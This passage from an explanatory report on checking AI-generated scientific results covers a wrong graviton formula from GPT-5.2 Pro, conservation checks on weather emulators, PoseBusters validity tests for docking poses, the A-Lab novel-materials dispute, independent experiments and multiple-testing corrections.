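| Soft theorem | A gluon with vanishing momentum contributes only the universal factor | Holds | Holds, and is easiest to see for the last gluon |

The last entry takes one line to confirm. For any number of gluons, the final factor in GPT-5.2 Pro's formula is exactly the soft factor for the last gluon, and the remaining factors become the formula for one gluon fewer.

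These checks made the conjecture more believable, but the paper also derives the decay formula from the recursion, which is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams in the textbook method. This derivation proves the formula for any number of gluons.

### A graviton formula that passed its checks and was wrong

The next project was to find the matching amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In a transcript that OpenAI (2026) published, a physicist gives GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and two conditions for the new answer. The amplitude had to stay the same under any relabelling of the gravitons, and it had to obey a soft theorem in which the factor for graviton 1 was the sum of the sizes of its cross products with all the others.

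GPT-5.2 Pro soon proposed a formula. The formula sums over every way of linking all the gravitons without forming a loop, and each term is the product of the sizes of the cross products along the links. It is symmetric by construction. When vector 1 shrinks, the largest terms are those in which graviton 1 has a single link, and they give exactly the soft factor that the physicist had specified. The model at first called the formula a target that still needed proof, then argued for it in its next reply. It withdrew the formula as wrong in general only after a more explicit derivation some 30 pages later in the transcript.

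A third check would have taken a minute and exposed the mistake at the start. For three gravitons, the symmetries of space and time fix the amplitude. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the size of one cross product. All three cross products have the same size when the vectors sum to zero, so the first proposal gives three times the square of that size. Doubling every vector, a form of dimensional analysis, multiplies the correct answer by 4 and the proposal by 16.

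The physicist also got one of the two conditions wrong by leaving a factor of ½ out of the soft theorem, so the correct four-graviton formula would have failed the test as first stated. GPT-5.2 Pro found the missing ½ in its explicit calculation but suggested removing it by doubling all the amplitudes, which cannot work because both sides of the theorem would double. The physicist later told the model to include the ½. A plausibility check should in principle never reject a correct result, but only if the checker has stated the condition correctly.

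### How physicists and students check answers

Physics teachers regularly tell students to check whether an answer makes sense. Odden (2020), in *What does it mean to "make sense" of physics?*, lists the usual methods as unit checks, limiting cases, order-of-magnitude estimates and examining the relationships between variables. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes extreme cases as a standard tool among physicists, who compare the formula's result with what they expect to happen physically.

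Students seldom use these methods without a prompt. In one examination question studied in *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013), checking units could have alerted 33 per cent of 40 students to a mistake, compared with only 10 per cent of 42 on another part of the examination, so the value of the check depends a good deal on the problem. Students who were told to check units in a second examination did so successfully, which suggests that many know how to do the check but do not think of it.

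Limits seem to be harder. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) found that students could check that an electric potential falls to zero far from its source, but had more trouble checking how it falls. The same distinction separated the doubled rocket formula from the correct one. *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses* notes that beginners tend to put numbers into an equation as early as possible and leave out the units they could use to check their work. Putting numbers in early also removes the symbols needed to take a limit.

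People can name good checks for a calculation that they cannot do. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students described how they would judge an AI-generated solution before they saw the problem. Their criteria included units, signs and whether the result was physically reasonable. When they tried the problem themselves, 12 of the 20 did not reach a consistent result, mostly because they could not set up and evaluate the integrals.

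Naming the checks does not ensure that people will apply them. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (2026) reports that many groups of students gave an AI solution high marks largely because it looked polished, with no clear sign that they had checked the physics. Other students wrongly criticised the solution because of their own misunderstandings. These findings come from students in courses and are weak evidence of how often working physicists make the same mistakes.

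### What software can do

Computers can carry out most of these checks once someone has specified them. Unit-checking software can reject a formula that adds a mass to a length, and computer algebra systems can work out many limits. To test a symmetry, a program can choose random vectors that sum to zero, evaluate the formula before and after relabelling, and repeat this thousands of times. A single failure rules out the formula, unless rounding caused it. According to its output, GPT-5.2 Pro ran a numerical test of this kind on the soft limit of its five-graviton formula.

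*Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) found that existing automatic graders had trouble with unit conversion, for example when the reference answer was 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m and the model's answer was 600 nm, which is the same length. The paper's solution was to apply fixed rules first and have a language model recheck any answer the rules rejected, so an answer counts as wrong only if both reject it. This reduces the number of correct answers marked wrong, but it can also let through more wrong answers.

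Choosing the conditions is much harder to automate. A program that tested GPT-5.2 Pro's gluon formula for cyclic symmetry might wrongly reject it, because the formula applies only when gluon 1 is the one that decays. The simple form of the soft theorem holds at tree level, but quantum loops modify it, so a test that uses this form could reject a correct loop calculation. Someone who has learned the theorem from a textbook can do the four-gluon check without being able to calculate the amplitude. Knowing whether the theorem applies to a new result, and with what factor, requires a much better understanding of the theory, and even the physicist in the graviton project left out the ½ at first.

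## Conservation laws and physical validity in predicted data

Many machine results are lists of numbers rather than formulas. A weather model produces millions of numbers for each forecast, and a model of molecules may produce coordinates for thousands of atoms. Nobody can check such a list by taking a limiting case, as they might with a formula, but a program can check the plausibility of the whole list using laws that any real molecule or atmosphere must obey.

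### A budget check, step by step

A conservation law forbids a quantity such as mass or energy from appearing or vanishing without a cause. For any region and any period,

change in stock = inflow − outflow + sources

where the sources are whatever the region gains in other ways, with losses counted as negative.

Suppose a model simulates a reservoir for one day. It predicts that rivers bring in 3.0 million cubic metres of water, 1.5 million leave through the dam, and evaporation exceeds rainfall by 0.1 million. The stored volume should therefore rise by 3.0 − 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 million cubic metres. But the model predicts a rise of only 0.8 million, from 50.0 to 50.8 million, which leaves 0.6 million cubic metres unaccounted for.

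The gap is only 1.2 per cent of the water in the reservoir, but it is 43 per cent of the expected change. To set a tolerance, the checker has to ask what could legitimately cause a gap. If up to 0.1 million cubic metres a day can seep into the ground, and rounding the five figures can account for up to 0.25, the tolerance should be about 0.35 and the simulation fails. With a tolerance of 2 per cent of the water in the reservoir, chosen because it is a round number, the checker would have missed the error.

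A closed budget can also hide errors. If the model overstated both the inflow and the outflow by 1.0, the sum would still balance.

Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, apply the same check to the atmosphere, where the change in stored water should equal evaporation minus precipitation. Their AI model is an emulator, a neural network that imitates a slower physics-based simulation. To find out how large a gap is normal, they first checked a year of output from the original simulation. On average, its precipitation needed a correction of 0.024 per cent to make the water balance, but the corrections for single six-hour steps had a standard deviation of 2.22 per cent because the output was averaged over time. A 3 per cent gap is therefore unremarkable in one step but would be a serious error as an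 average over a year.

### PoseBusters and the molecules that could not exist

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a pocket of a protein. Researchers usually count a predicted position, or pose, as accurate if its atoms lie within 2 ångströms of their places in the experimental structure, on a root-mean-square average. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, shorter than a typical bond between carbon atoms.) *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) showed that a pose can meet this standard and still be physically impossible.

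Their software first checks that the prediction has the same atoms, bonds and handedness as the real molecule. It then checks the ligand's shape. Bond lengths and angles may fall outside their standard limits by at most 25 per cent, and the atoms of an aromatic ring must lie within 0.25 ångströms of a shared plane. Finally, it looks for collisions and rejects a pose if a ligand atom and a protein atom are closer than three-quarters of the sum of their radii.

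Buttenschoen and colleagues chose tolerances that nearly all experimental structures meet. For example, PoseBusters calculates the ratio of the ligand's energy to the average energy of 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule. Earlier researchers had proposed a maximum ratio of 7, which about 5 per cent of the experimental ligands in one database exceed. PoseBusters allows a ratio of 100, which rejects only one structure in each of its two test sets. This higher limit keeps false alarms rare but presumably misses some strained molecules.

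On 85 well-known protein-ligand complexes, the AI method DiffDock placed 72 per cent of ligands accurately, ahead of the conventional programs Gold (67 per cent) and AutoDock Vina (58 per cent). When poses also had to pass every check, Gold scored 64 per cent, Vina 56 and DiffDock 47. Another AI method, TankBind, fell from 59 per cent to 6. On 308 newer complexes that the AI methods had not trained on, DiffDock scored 12 per cent by the same standard, against 55 for Gold and 58 for Vina.

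AI methods have improved a great deal since then. Newer "cofolding" models predict the protein and the ligand together. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) report in *Pearl* that their model produced an accurate and valid pose for 84.7 per cent of the PoseBusters complexes, counting the best of five attempts. Dropping the validity requirement would have raised the score by only 0.4 percentage points. In *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps*, Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues (2026) compare several models on 196 complexes from a newer benchmark, Runs N' Poses. The first two columns of figures below give their single-pose results, and the last column is the second divided by the first.

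| Model | Valid (%) | Valid and accurate (%) | Accurate, given valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 66.3 | 53.5 | 81 |
| Boltz-2 | 67.9 | 50.1 | 74 |
| Chai-1 | 71.2 | 49.5 | 70 |
| Boltz-1x | 93.7 | 62.2 | 66 |
| Pearl (2026 development version) | 96.7 | 67.8 | 70 |

The models' training data end at different dates, so the comparison is rough. Still, between a fifth and a third of the poses that passed were in the wrong place.

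When a model generates many poses for one complex, validity does not help much in choosing among them. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, examined sets of 25 poses from seven models. In 6.2 per cent of the sets no pose was valid, and a user could discard those sets. But in about three-quarters of all sets, either every pose was accurate or none was, so no way of choosing could have changed the outcome. Agreement among the 25 poses was a better guide. Given one complex where the chosen pose was right and one where it was wrong, agreement ranked the right one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a standard confidence score. Agreement does not prove that a pose is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake 25 times.

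The checks also raise some false alarms. Scarpellini and colleagues found that PoseBusters can report a collision where a ligand is properly bound to a metal ion, because it uses the radii of neutral atoms. Other checks can pass because there is nothing to test. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) extracted the protein pocket without any water or helper molecules, so six of the 22 tests had nothing for the ligand to collide with.

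### Mass, energy and balance in weather forecasts

Most machine-learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional physics-based model. They learn to match the data, usually without being required to conserve mass or energy. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020, checking budgets of conserved quantities and geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, the force from differences in air pressure and the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, so the pressure field largely determines the large-scale wind.

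| Model | Drift in water (% per day) | Drift in energy (% per day) | Excess wind imbalance at day 10 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS HRES (conventional) | −0.101 | −0.010 | 0.2 |
| NeuralGCM (physics solver plus neural network) | +0.018 | +0.003 | −0.5 |
| GraphCast | +0.185 | −0.002 | 2.1 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.270 | −0.018 | 1.8 |
| FuXi | no data | no data | 28.8 |

All these figures are relative to ERA5, whose budgets do not quite balance because observations keep adjusting it. The conventional model's energy drifts more than GraphCast's, but by day 10 FuXi's winds are largely inconsistent with its pressure field. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) had already found a growing mismatch of this kind in Pangu-Weather.

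A smaller imbalance is not always better. The models were also closer than ERA5 to hydrostatic balance, in which air pressure exactly supports the weight of the air above. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. A model that minimises its average error blurs a storm whose position is uncertain, which makes the predicted weather unnaturally calm. The smallest scale that GraphCast reproduced well grew from about 320 km in 12-hour forecasts to 1,130 km in ten-day forecasts.

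### Whether violations make forecasts worse

The main argument for physical consistency is that small violations accumulate. If GraphCast's atmosphere kept gaining water at 0.185 per cent a day, it would hold about two-thirds more after a year. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained FuXi with and without corrections that conserve air, water and energy. The corrected version forecast rain clearly better, mostly because it stopped predicting drizzle in deserts, and it forecast other variables better from about day 4. The corrections also set negative rainfall to zero, so conservation may not explain all of the improvement. Subramaniam and Durran (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, likewise found that encouraging hydrostatic balance reduced errors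 mainly beyond 7 to 10 days.

Others can reply that accuracy is what forecasters need, and that they can measure it directly. Even the uncorrected FuXi beat the conventional European model on most variables other than rain. The European weather centre ECMWF has run its own machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers ruled out impossible values such as negative rain, which improved the rain forecasts, but did not consider conservation of mass or energy.

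Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, provide some of the best evidence that predictions can become more physically consistent without becoming much more accurate. They trained and ran the climate emulator ACE2 with and without its physical corrections. The corrections cut the largest drift in dry-air pressure from 1,332 pascals, more than 1 per cent of normal surface pressure, to 0.06 pascals. But they reduced the error in 24-hour temperature forecasts by only 1 per cent, and over ten days they made rain forecasts about 2 per cent worse.

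Each view seems right for a different use. Users can compare a three-day forecast with the real weather three days later, and after thousands of forecasts they know how accurate the model is, whether or not it conserves mass. Nobody can check a simulation of the 2080s that way yet, so its budgets for mass and other conserved quantities are among the few things a user can check today.

### How a check loses its force

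The user learns nothing from a budget check if the model's last step is to balance the budget. The emulator that Chapman and colleagues studied multiplies its predicted rain by whatever factor closes the water budget. Suppose evaporation is 100 units and stored water rises by 2, so 98 units must fall as rain. If the network predicts 80, the corrector multiplies by 1.225. If it predicts 40 with the same spatial pattern, the corrector multiplies by 2.45 and produces the same field.

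Training scored only the corrected rain, so nothing stopped the raw prediction from drifting. Over 18 rounds of training, the necessary correction grew from 2.4 to 24.1 per cent and the raw rainfall fell to about 20 per cent below its target. The delivered fields still closed the budget to the limit of the computer's precision. When Chapman and colleagues scored the raw prediction instead and penalised its imbalance, the correction fell below 1 per cent within one round. They did not show that the delivered forecasts had become worse, but a user who checked only that the budget closed would have missed the drift, which was visible in the size of the correction.

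Zhang and colleagues recommend also testing the model with its corrector switched off. In a small trial under that condition, versions of ACE2 trained with the corrector had 60 per cent larger rain errors at 24 hours than versions trained without it, but 13 per cent smaller errors at ten days. The researchers had expected the disadvantage to grow with time, so a corrector's effect on the underlying model is hard to predict.

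A check is also less informative when developers optimise a model to pass it. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, point out that a program can test validity while generating a molecule, whereas testing accuracy requires an experimental structure. They added a step that moves overlapping atoms apart and repairs bonds and rings. On 164 complexes, this step raised the share of valid Boltz-2 structures from 50 to 100 per cent, but the share of ligands in the right place stayed at 62 per cent.

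The repaired structures are more useful because overlapping atoms can spoil later simulations, but after repair every wrong structure passes the check too. In the earlier formula, s and m are then both 1, so confidence after a pass equals p, the confidence before the check. Boltz-2x, a version of Boltz-2 that steers towards valid structures, had a worse failure in one case, where all five of its poses converged on the same physically valid but incorrect position.

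Selection has the same effect as training. A user who generates poses until one passes will always end up with a passing pose, accurate or not. One remedy is to keep some checks out of the process. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues did not correct for strain from twisted bonds or for the placement of hydrogen atoms, so checking those properties could still provide some evidence about their structures.

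### Choosing the law and interpreting a violation

Anyone who can install software can run PoseBusters or add up a water budget, but deciding which budget should balance takes knowledge of the system. For example, the mass of dry air over the whole globe is constant during a forecast, but the mass over Norway is not, because air blows in and out. Approximate laws need even more care because they hold only under certain conditions. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) tests geostrophic balance only where the Rossby number, which compares the wind's own acceleration with the Coriolis force, is below 0.1. Where the number is higher, a correct forecast might well fail the test.

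The checker also has to decide what a violation means. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) notes that hydrostatic balance probably breaks down near a hurricane, where air accelerates upwards, so a departure from it there may be a sign that the model is right. Sometimes the reference is at fault. In one of Kasteleyn and colleagues' tests, of how temperature falls with height, the conventional model did worse than Pangu-Weather against ERA5 but beat the machine-learned models against its own record of the weather.

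Very occasionally, an apparent violation of a conservation law reveals new physics. In the 1920s physicists found that the electrons from beta decay, a form of radioactivity, carried off less energy than the nucleus lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up exact conservation of energy, but in 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle took the rest. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. The discrepancy was in measurements of real nuclei, whereas one in a model's prediction is far more likely to be a mistake. A physicist who suspected otherwise would have to measure the real system.

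## Independent experiment

Measuring the real system can expose errors that rechecking the data or the algebra would not. An independent experiment is a new observation that could have contradicted the result, made with apparatus or samples that did not supply the machine's data. Suppose a second hospital tests the blood pressure drug on new patients but borrows the first clinic's faulty cuffs for the drug group. It will probably find a fall again, but this will be very weak evidence that the drug works.

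The observation can come before the machine's answer, as long as the machine had no access to it. José Penadés's finding about superbugs came before the answer from Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, but it was unpublished, so it could still have counted against that answer.

### Repeating a measurement and testing a new prediction

The simplest experiment repeats the original measurement. If the fall of 8 mmHg was luck, new patients will probably show a smaller one, and if the old cuffs were faulty, measuring with new ones will reveal it. A repeat is much less useful for detecting a mistaken explanation, because an explanation that fit the first result will also fit the same result the second time.

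Testing a new prediction can be a better check. Suppose the makers of a blood pressure drug believe that it works by blocking a hormone. The drug should then have almost no effect on patients who produce very little of that hormone. Their readings would still fall if the cuffs read too low or the drug worked in some other way, so the test could reveal either mistake.

As with any check, the value of a pass depends on how often a false claim would also pass. If one in ten of a machine's hypotheses is right and an experiment confirms 80 per cent of the right ones, the chance that a passing hypothesis is right is 15 per cent when half of the wrong ones also pass, and 64 per cent when only 5 per cent do. Asking before the experiment starts what it would show if the claim were false therefore helps. If the result would be much the same, the money would be better spent on a different experiment.

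### The experimenters' regress

All this assumes that the experiment itself works. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that there may be no independent way to know, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarizes the problem as a circle in which a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Scientists who disagree about the outcome will therefore disagree about whose apparatus is good. Collins concluded that scientists settle such disputes through negotiation, shaped by careers and other interests.

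Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes an early example from the 1660s, when Christiaan Huygens put a tube of water inside an air pump. The water should fall as the pump removes the air that holds it up, but water purged of dissolved air stayed where it was. Huygens thought this showed that the pump was good, but Robert Boyle thought it showed the opposite. Even after watching it happen in London in 1663, Boyle wanted a pressure gauge, because enough air might remain to support three or four feet of water. Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump and, in results published in 2015, found that purged water does fall once the pressure is low enough. He estimates that the old pumps left more than 0.15 atmospheres of pressure. Boyle's suspicion was sound, since a full atmosphere supports about 34 feet of water and 0.15 atmospheres would support about five.

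A gauge could have settled the argument because it does not depend on how purged water behaves. The usual reply to Collins appeals to this kind of independence. Boyd argues that useful calibration relies on a signal other than the one in dispute, and on procedures that physicists already have reason to trust. Those procedures may need correcting later, but physicists can test the apparatus without assuming the disputed result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of testing a new spectrometer on the known spectrum of hydrogen.

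Independent instruments offer another way to check a result. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that several kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots in cells. Light and electron microscopes go wrong in different ways, so they are very unlikely to produce the same false pattern.

Collins's best case, which is harder to answer, is Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. Nobody had a known source of gravitational waves to calibrate a detector with, so Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors instead. They picked up the pulses, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Weber also reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart. According to Nautilus, physicists had agreed by 1975 that his claim was unsubstantiated.

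A defender of Weber could say that real waves might not resemble the test pulses. Franklin answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this case is not typical, because in most experiments the test signal is plainly an adequate substitute. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes the middle position that the dispute was both social and evidential. The measurements alone may not have forced a conclusion, but physicists also had good reasons to trust some experimenters more than others.

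The regress is a practical danger for anyone who uses an automated laboratory to test a machine's predictions. If the laboratory's software also determines whether the predicted substance is present, the laboratory's successes are weak evidence that the software is any good.

### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that it made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of crystals that computers predict to be stable. Robots mixed the powdered ingredients, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles. These strong reflections appear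 as peaks in the measurement. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

Software identified each product in two steps. First, a neural network compared the measured peaks with simulated peaks for the predicted target and for known crystals made of the same elements. A second program then ran a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up half of the product's weight or less, A-Lab tried further recipes.

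Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious doubts about the analysis. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in going through the diffraction patterns of all 43 claimed compounds, two of which had needed human help. They worked from digitised copies of the published graphs and do not present their own fits as definitive. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 that the Berkeley team had classed as full successes:

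| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common error concerned disorder. In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms have separate positions. In many real crystals, similar metals share the same positions at random. This happens in mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The predicted order would add a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The width of the crystal's repeating unit also fits the known mixtures. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel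 oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The sample's width is about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel.

For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the same experiment would almost certainly have supported the prediction of an ordered crystal even if it were false. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals produce nearly identical patterns.

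Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist who suspects a new material should first try to explain the pattern with known compounds, leftover ingredients and mixtures of them. A good fit to the hoped-for structure is not enough if one of these fits as well.

### The response and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he believed confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

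Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* (*Nature*, January 2026) that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which stated that 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports as far as the team knew. The team also re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets.

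The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) no longer has the word "novel" in its title. It counts a partly disordered form of a target as a success, because standard calculations cannot represent a position that two elements share. In all 36 cases, the team could fit the measured pattern satisfactorily only by including the target.

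The two groups were partly answering different questions. A-Lab may well have made most of its target substances, if disorder does not matter for the intended use. It did not show that any of them was new to science, and the claim of novelty had drawn most of the attention. The original figure still circulates. *Linking Synthetic Materials Chemistry to Electrocatalytic Performance*, a review published about four months after the correction, describes 41 "previously unreported" compounds.

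The missing skill was solid-state crystallography. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinement was at a "completely novice human level", but a better fitting program would have solved only part of the problem. Someone also had to know that elements often replace each other in these crystals, which known compounds could form from the ingredients, and where to look for earlier reports. Palgrave had this knowledge and could see from the published graphs that something was wrong. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, thinks that a knowledgeable person will have to do this work until AI systems learn to account for different elements sharing positions in a crystal.

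### Making predicted compounds by hand

A later experiment applied a stricter standard. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. Such databases rest on physics calculations, and researchers increasingly use generative AI to propose candidates and machine learning to screen them. The team melted the ingredients in an electric arc, heated promising samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and compared the diffraction patterns with both ordered and disordered models. They counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

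Three of the 34 succeeded, and each made up more than 90 per cent of its sample by weight. Three others formed the predicted structure, but two were already known and the third closely resembled a known compound. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal. Most of the rest separated into mixtures or formed something the team could not identify. Even this careful team at first overlooked earlier reports of three compounds, partly because the databases do not reliably mark which materials are known.

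A quick screen for disorder might have saved some of this work. A program that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone gave nine of the ten disordered compounds more than 50 per cent and the three successes 20 per cent or less.

The success rate for one group of predictions may be a poor guide to the rate for another. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 15 of 16 compounds from a single well-understood chemical family formed as predicted. In another project, which looked for sulfides and selenides, none of the 15 compounds did.

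### From liver cells to patients

Biologists have also begun to test hypotheses from AI agents. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring disease. Peltz chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

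Peltz's own choices provide a useful comparison, but a very small one. If two of the five drugs would work regardless of who chose them, there would be a 30 per cent chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. Google DeepMind's account does not give the number of cell samples or the size of the effects. The result is a good reason to study the two drugs further, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent chooses better than an expert. A drug that works on cells in a dish may still fail in patients.

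Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and design the molecule. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues reported a trial in which 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among those who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. With only 18 and 17 patients in these two groups, the margins of error overlapped. The trial's main purpose was to test safety.

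Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so the drug may not be available to doctors until 2029 or 2030. Better AI might speed up recruitment or paperwork, but it cannot make the disease progress faster, and researchers have to follow patients long enough to see a difference.

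### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain, and uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* traces the idea to two robots, Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genes and chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses. Eve screened possible drugs and focused more on finding good candidates efficiently. Many later laboratories follow Eve's approach, so they are suited to finding a better recipe but not necessarily to refuting a claim.

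A-Lab tried an average of about six recipes for each target and stopped when its software classified one as successful. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of failures as successes. Over six independent failures, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. A laboratory that keeps trying until it succeeds therefore needs a more reliable test of success than one that tries once.

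These laboratories are very good at handling, scheduling and routine measurement. A-Lab performed 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes another system that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. People still load supplies, clean sample holders and deal with equipment faults, but they no longer weigh every powder or watch every furnace. Consistent handling also removes some of the variation that makes experiments hard to repeat.

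People still hold much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work. For 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make, the reaction was too slow. Chemists routinely regrind the powder and reheat it at a higher temperature in such cases, but A-Lab's algorithm did not have that option. When the researchers did this by hand, they reported two more successes, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *SPACESHIP*, point out that people usually set the range of conditions that an autonomous laboratory explores. They built a system that determines on its own which conditions allow gold nanomaterials to form, so at least some of these limits can be removed.

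Some practical knowledge, such as how to coax a cell line into growing, is hard to write down. Google DeepMind describes text files called "skills", which contain instructions for an agent to carry out a task. People can share part of their practical knowledge through these files, but someone who has the knowledge must still write them, and may not think to mention what they do by habit.

Choosing controls also requires knowing what can go wrong. A control is a comparison sample with a known or expected outcome. In a test of a liver drug, cells that receive no drug show how much scarring to expect, and cells that receive a drug known to work show whether the test can detect an improvement. In a laboratory like A-Lab, staff could add powders whose identity they know but have not entered into the software. Ordinary pure compounds would be too easy to identify, and the A-Lab dispute suggests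 including the disordered form of a predicted crystal to see whether the software reports the ordered one.

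## Statistical testing

An automated laboratory that tries enough recipes, or an AI agent that tries enough analyses, will eventually report a false success by chance. Statistical testing measures how much chance could explain. Researchers apply it to machine results in three ways. They test whether a claimed effect is larger than chance would produce, test predictive models on data not used to train them, and check random samples of a machine's output to estimate its overall error rate.

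### The p-value and the cost of many tries

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated chance model were true. In the blood pressure trial with 50 patients in each group, the 8 mmHg gap lies 2.67 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.008. By convention, researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

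The chance that a drug works depends on what share of similar drugs work as well as on the trial result, so a p-value of 0.008 does not mean the drug has a 99.2 per cent chance of working. A small p-value is also evidence only against chance as the explanation, and does not rule out measurement error. If the clinic's blood pressure cuffs read 8 mmHg too low for the drug group, a trial with 200 patients in each group would give a p-value of about one in ten million for a useless drug.

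Suppose an agent compares the drug with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes and the drug affects none of them. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the chance of any false positive falls to about 5 per cent. Holm's method, which is a little less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

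If the 8 mmHg result was the best of 20, its p-value of 0.008 is above the corrected threshold of 0.0025 and is no longer significant. By chance alone, about one in seven sets of 20 tests would produce at least one p-value that small. But the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. If the drug truly lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg, this trial has a 76 per cent chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold and a 36 per cent chance at 0.0025.

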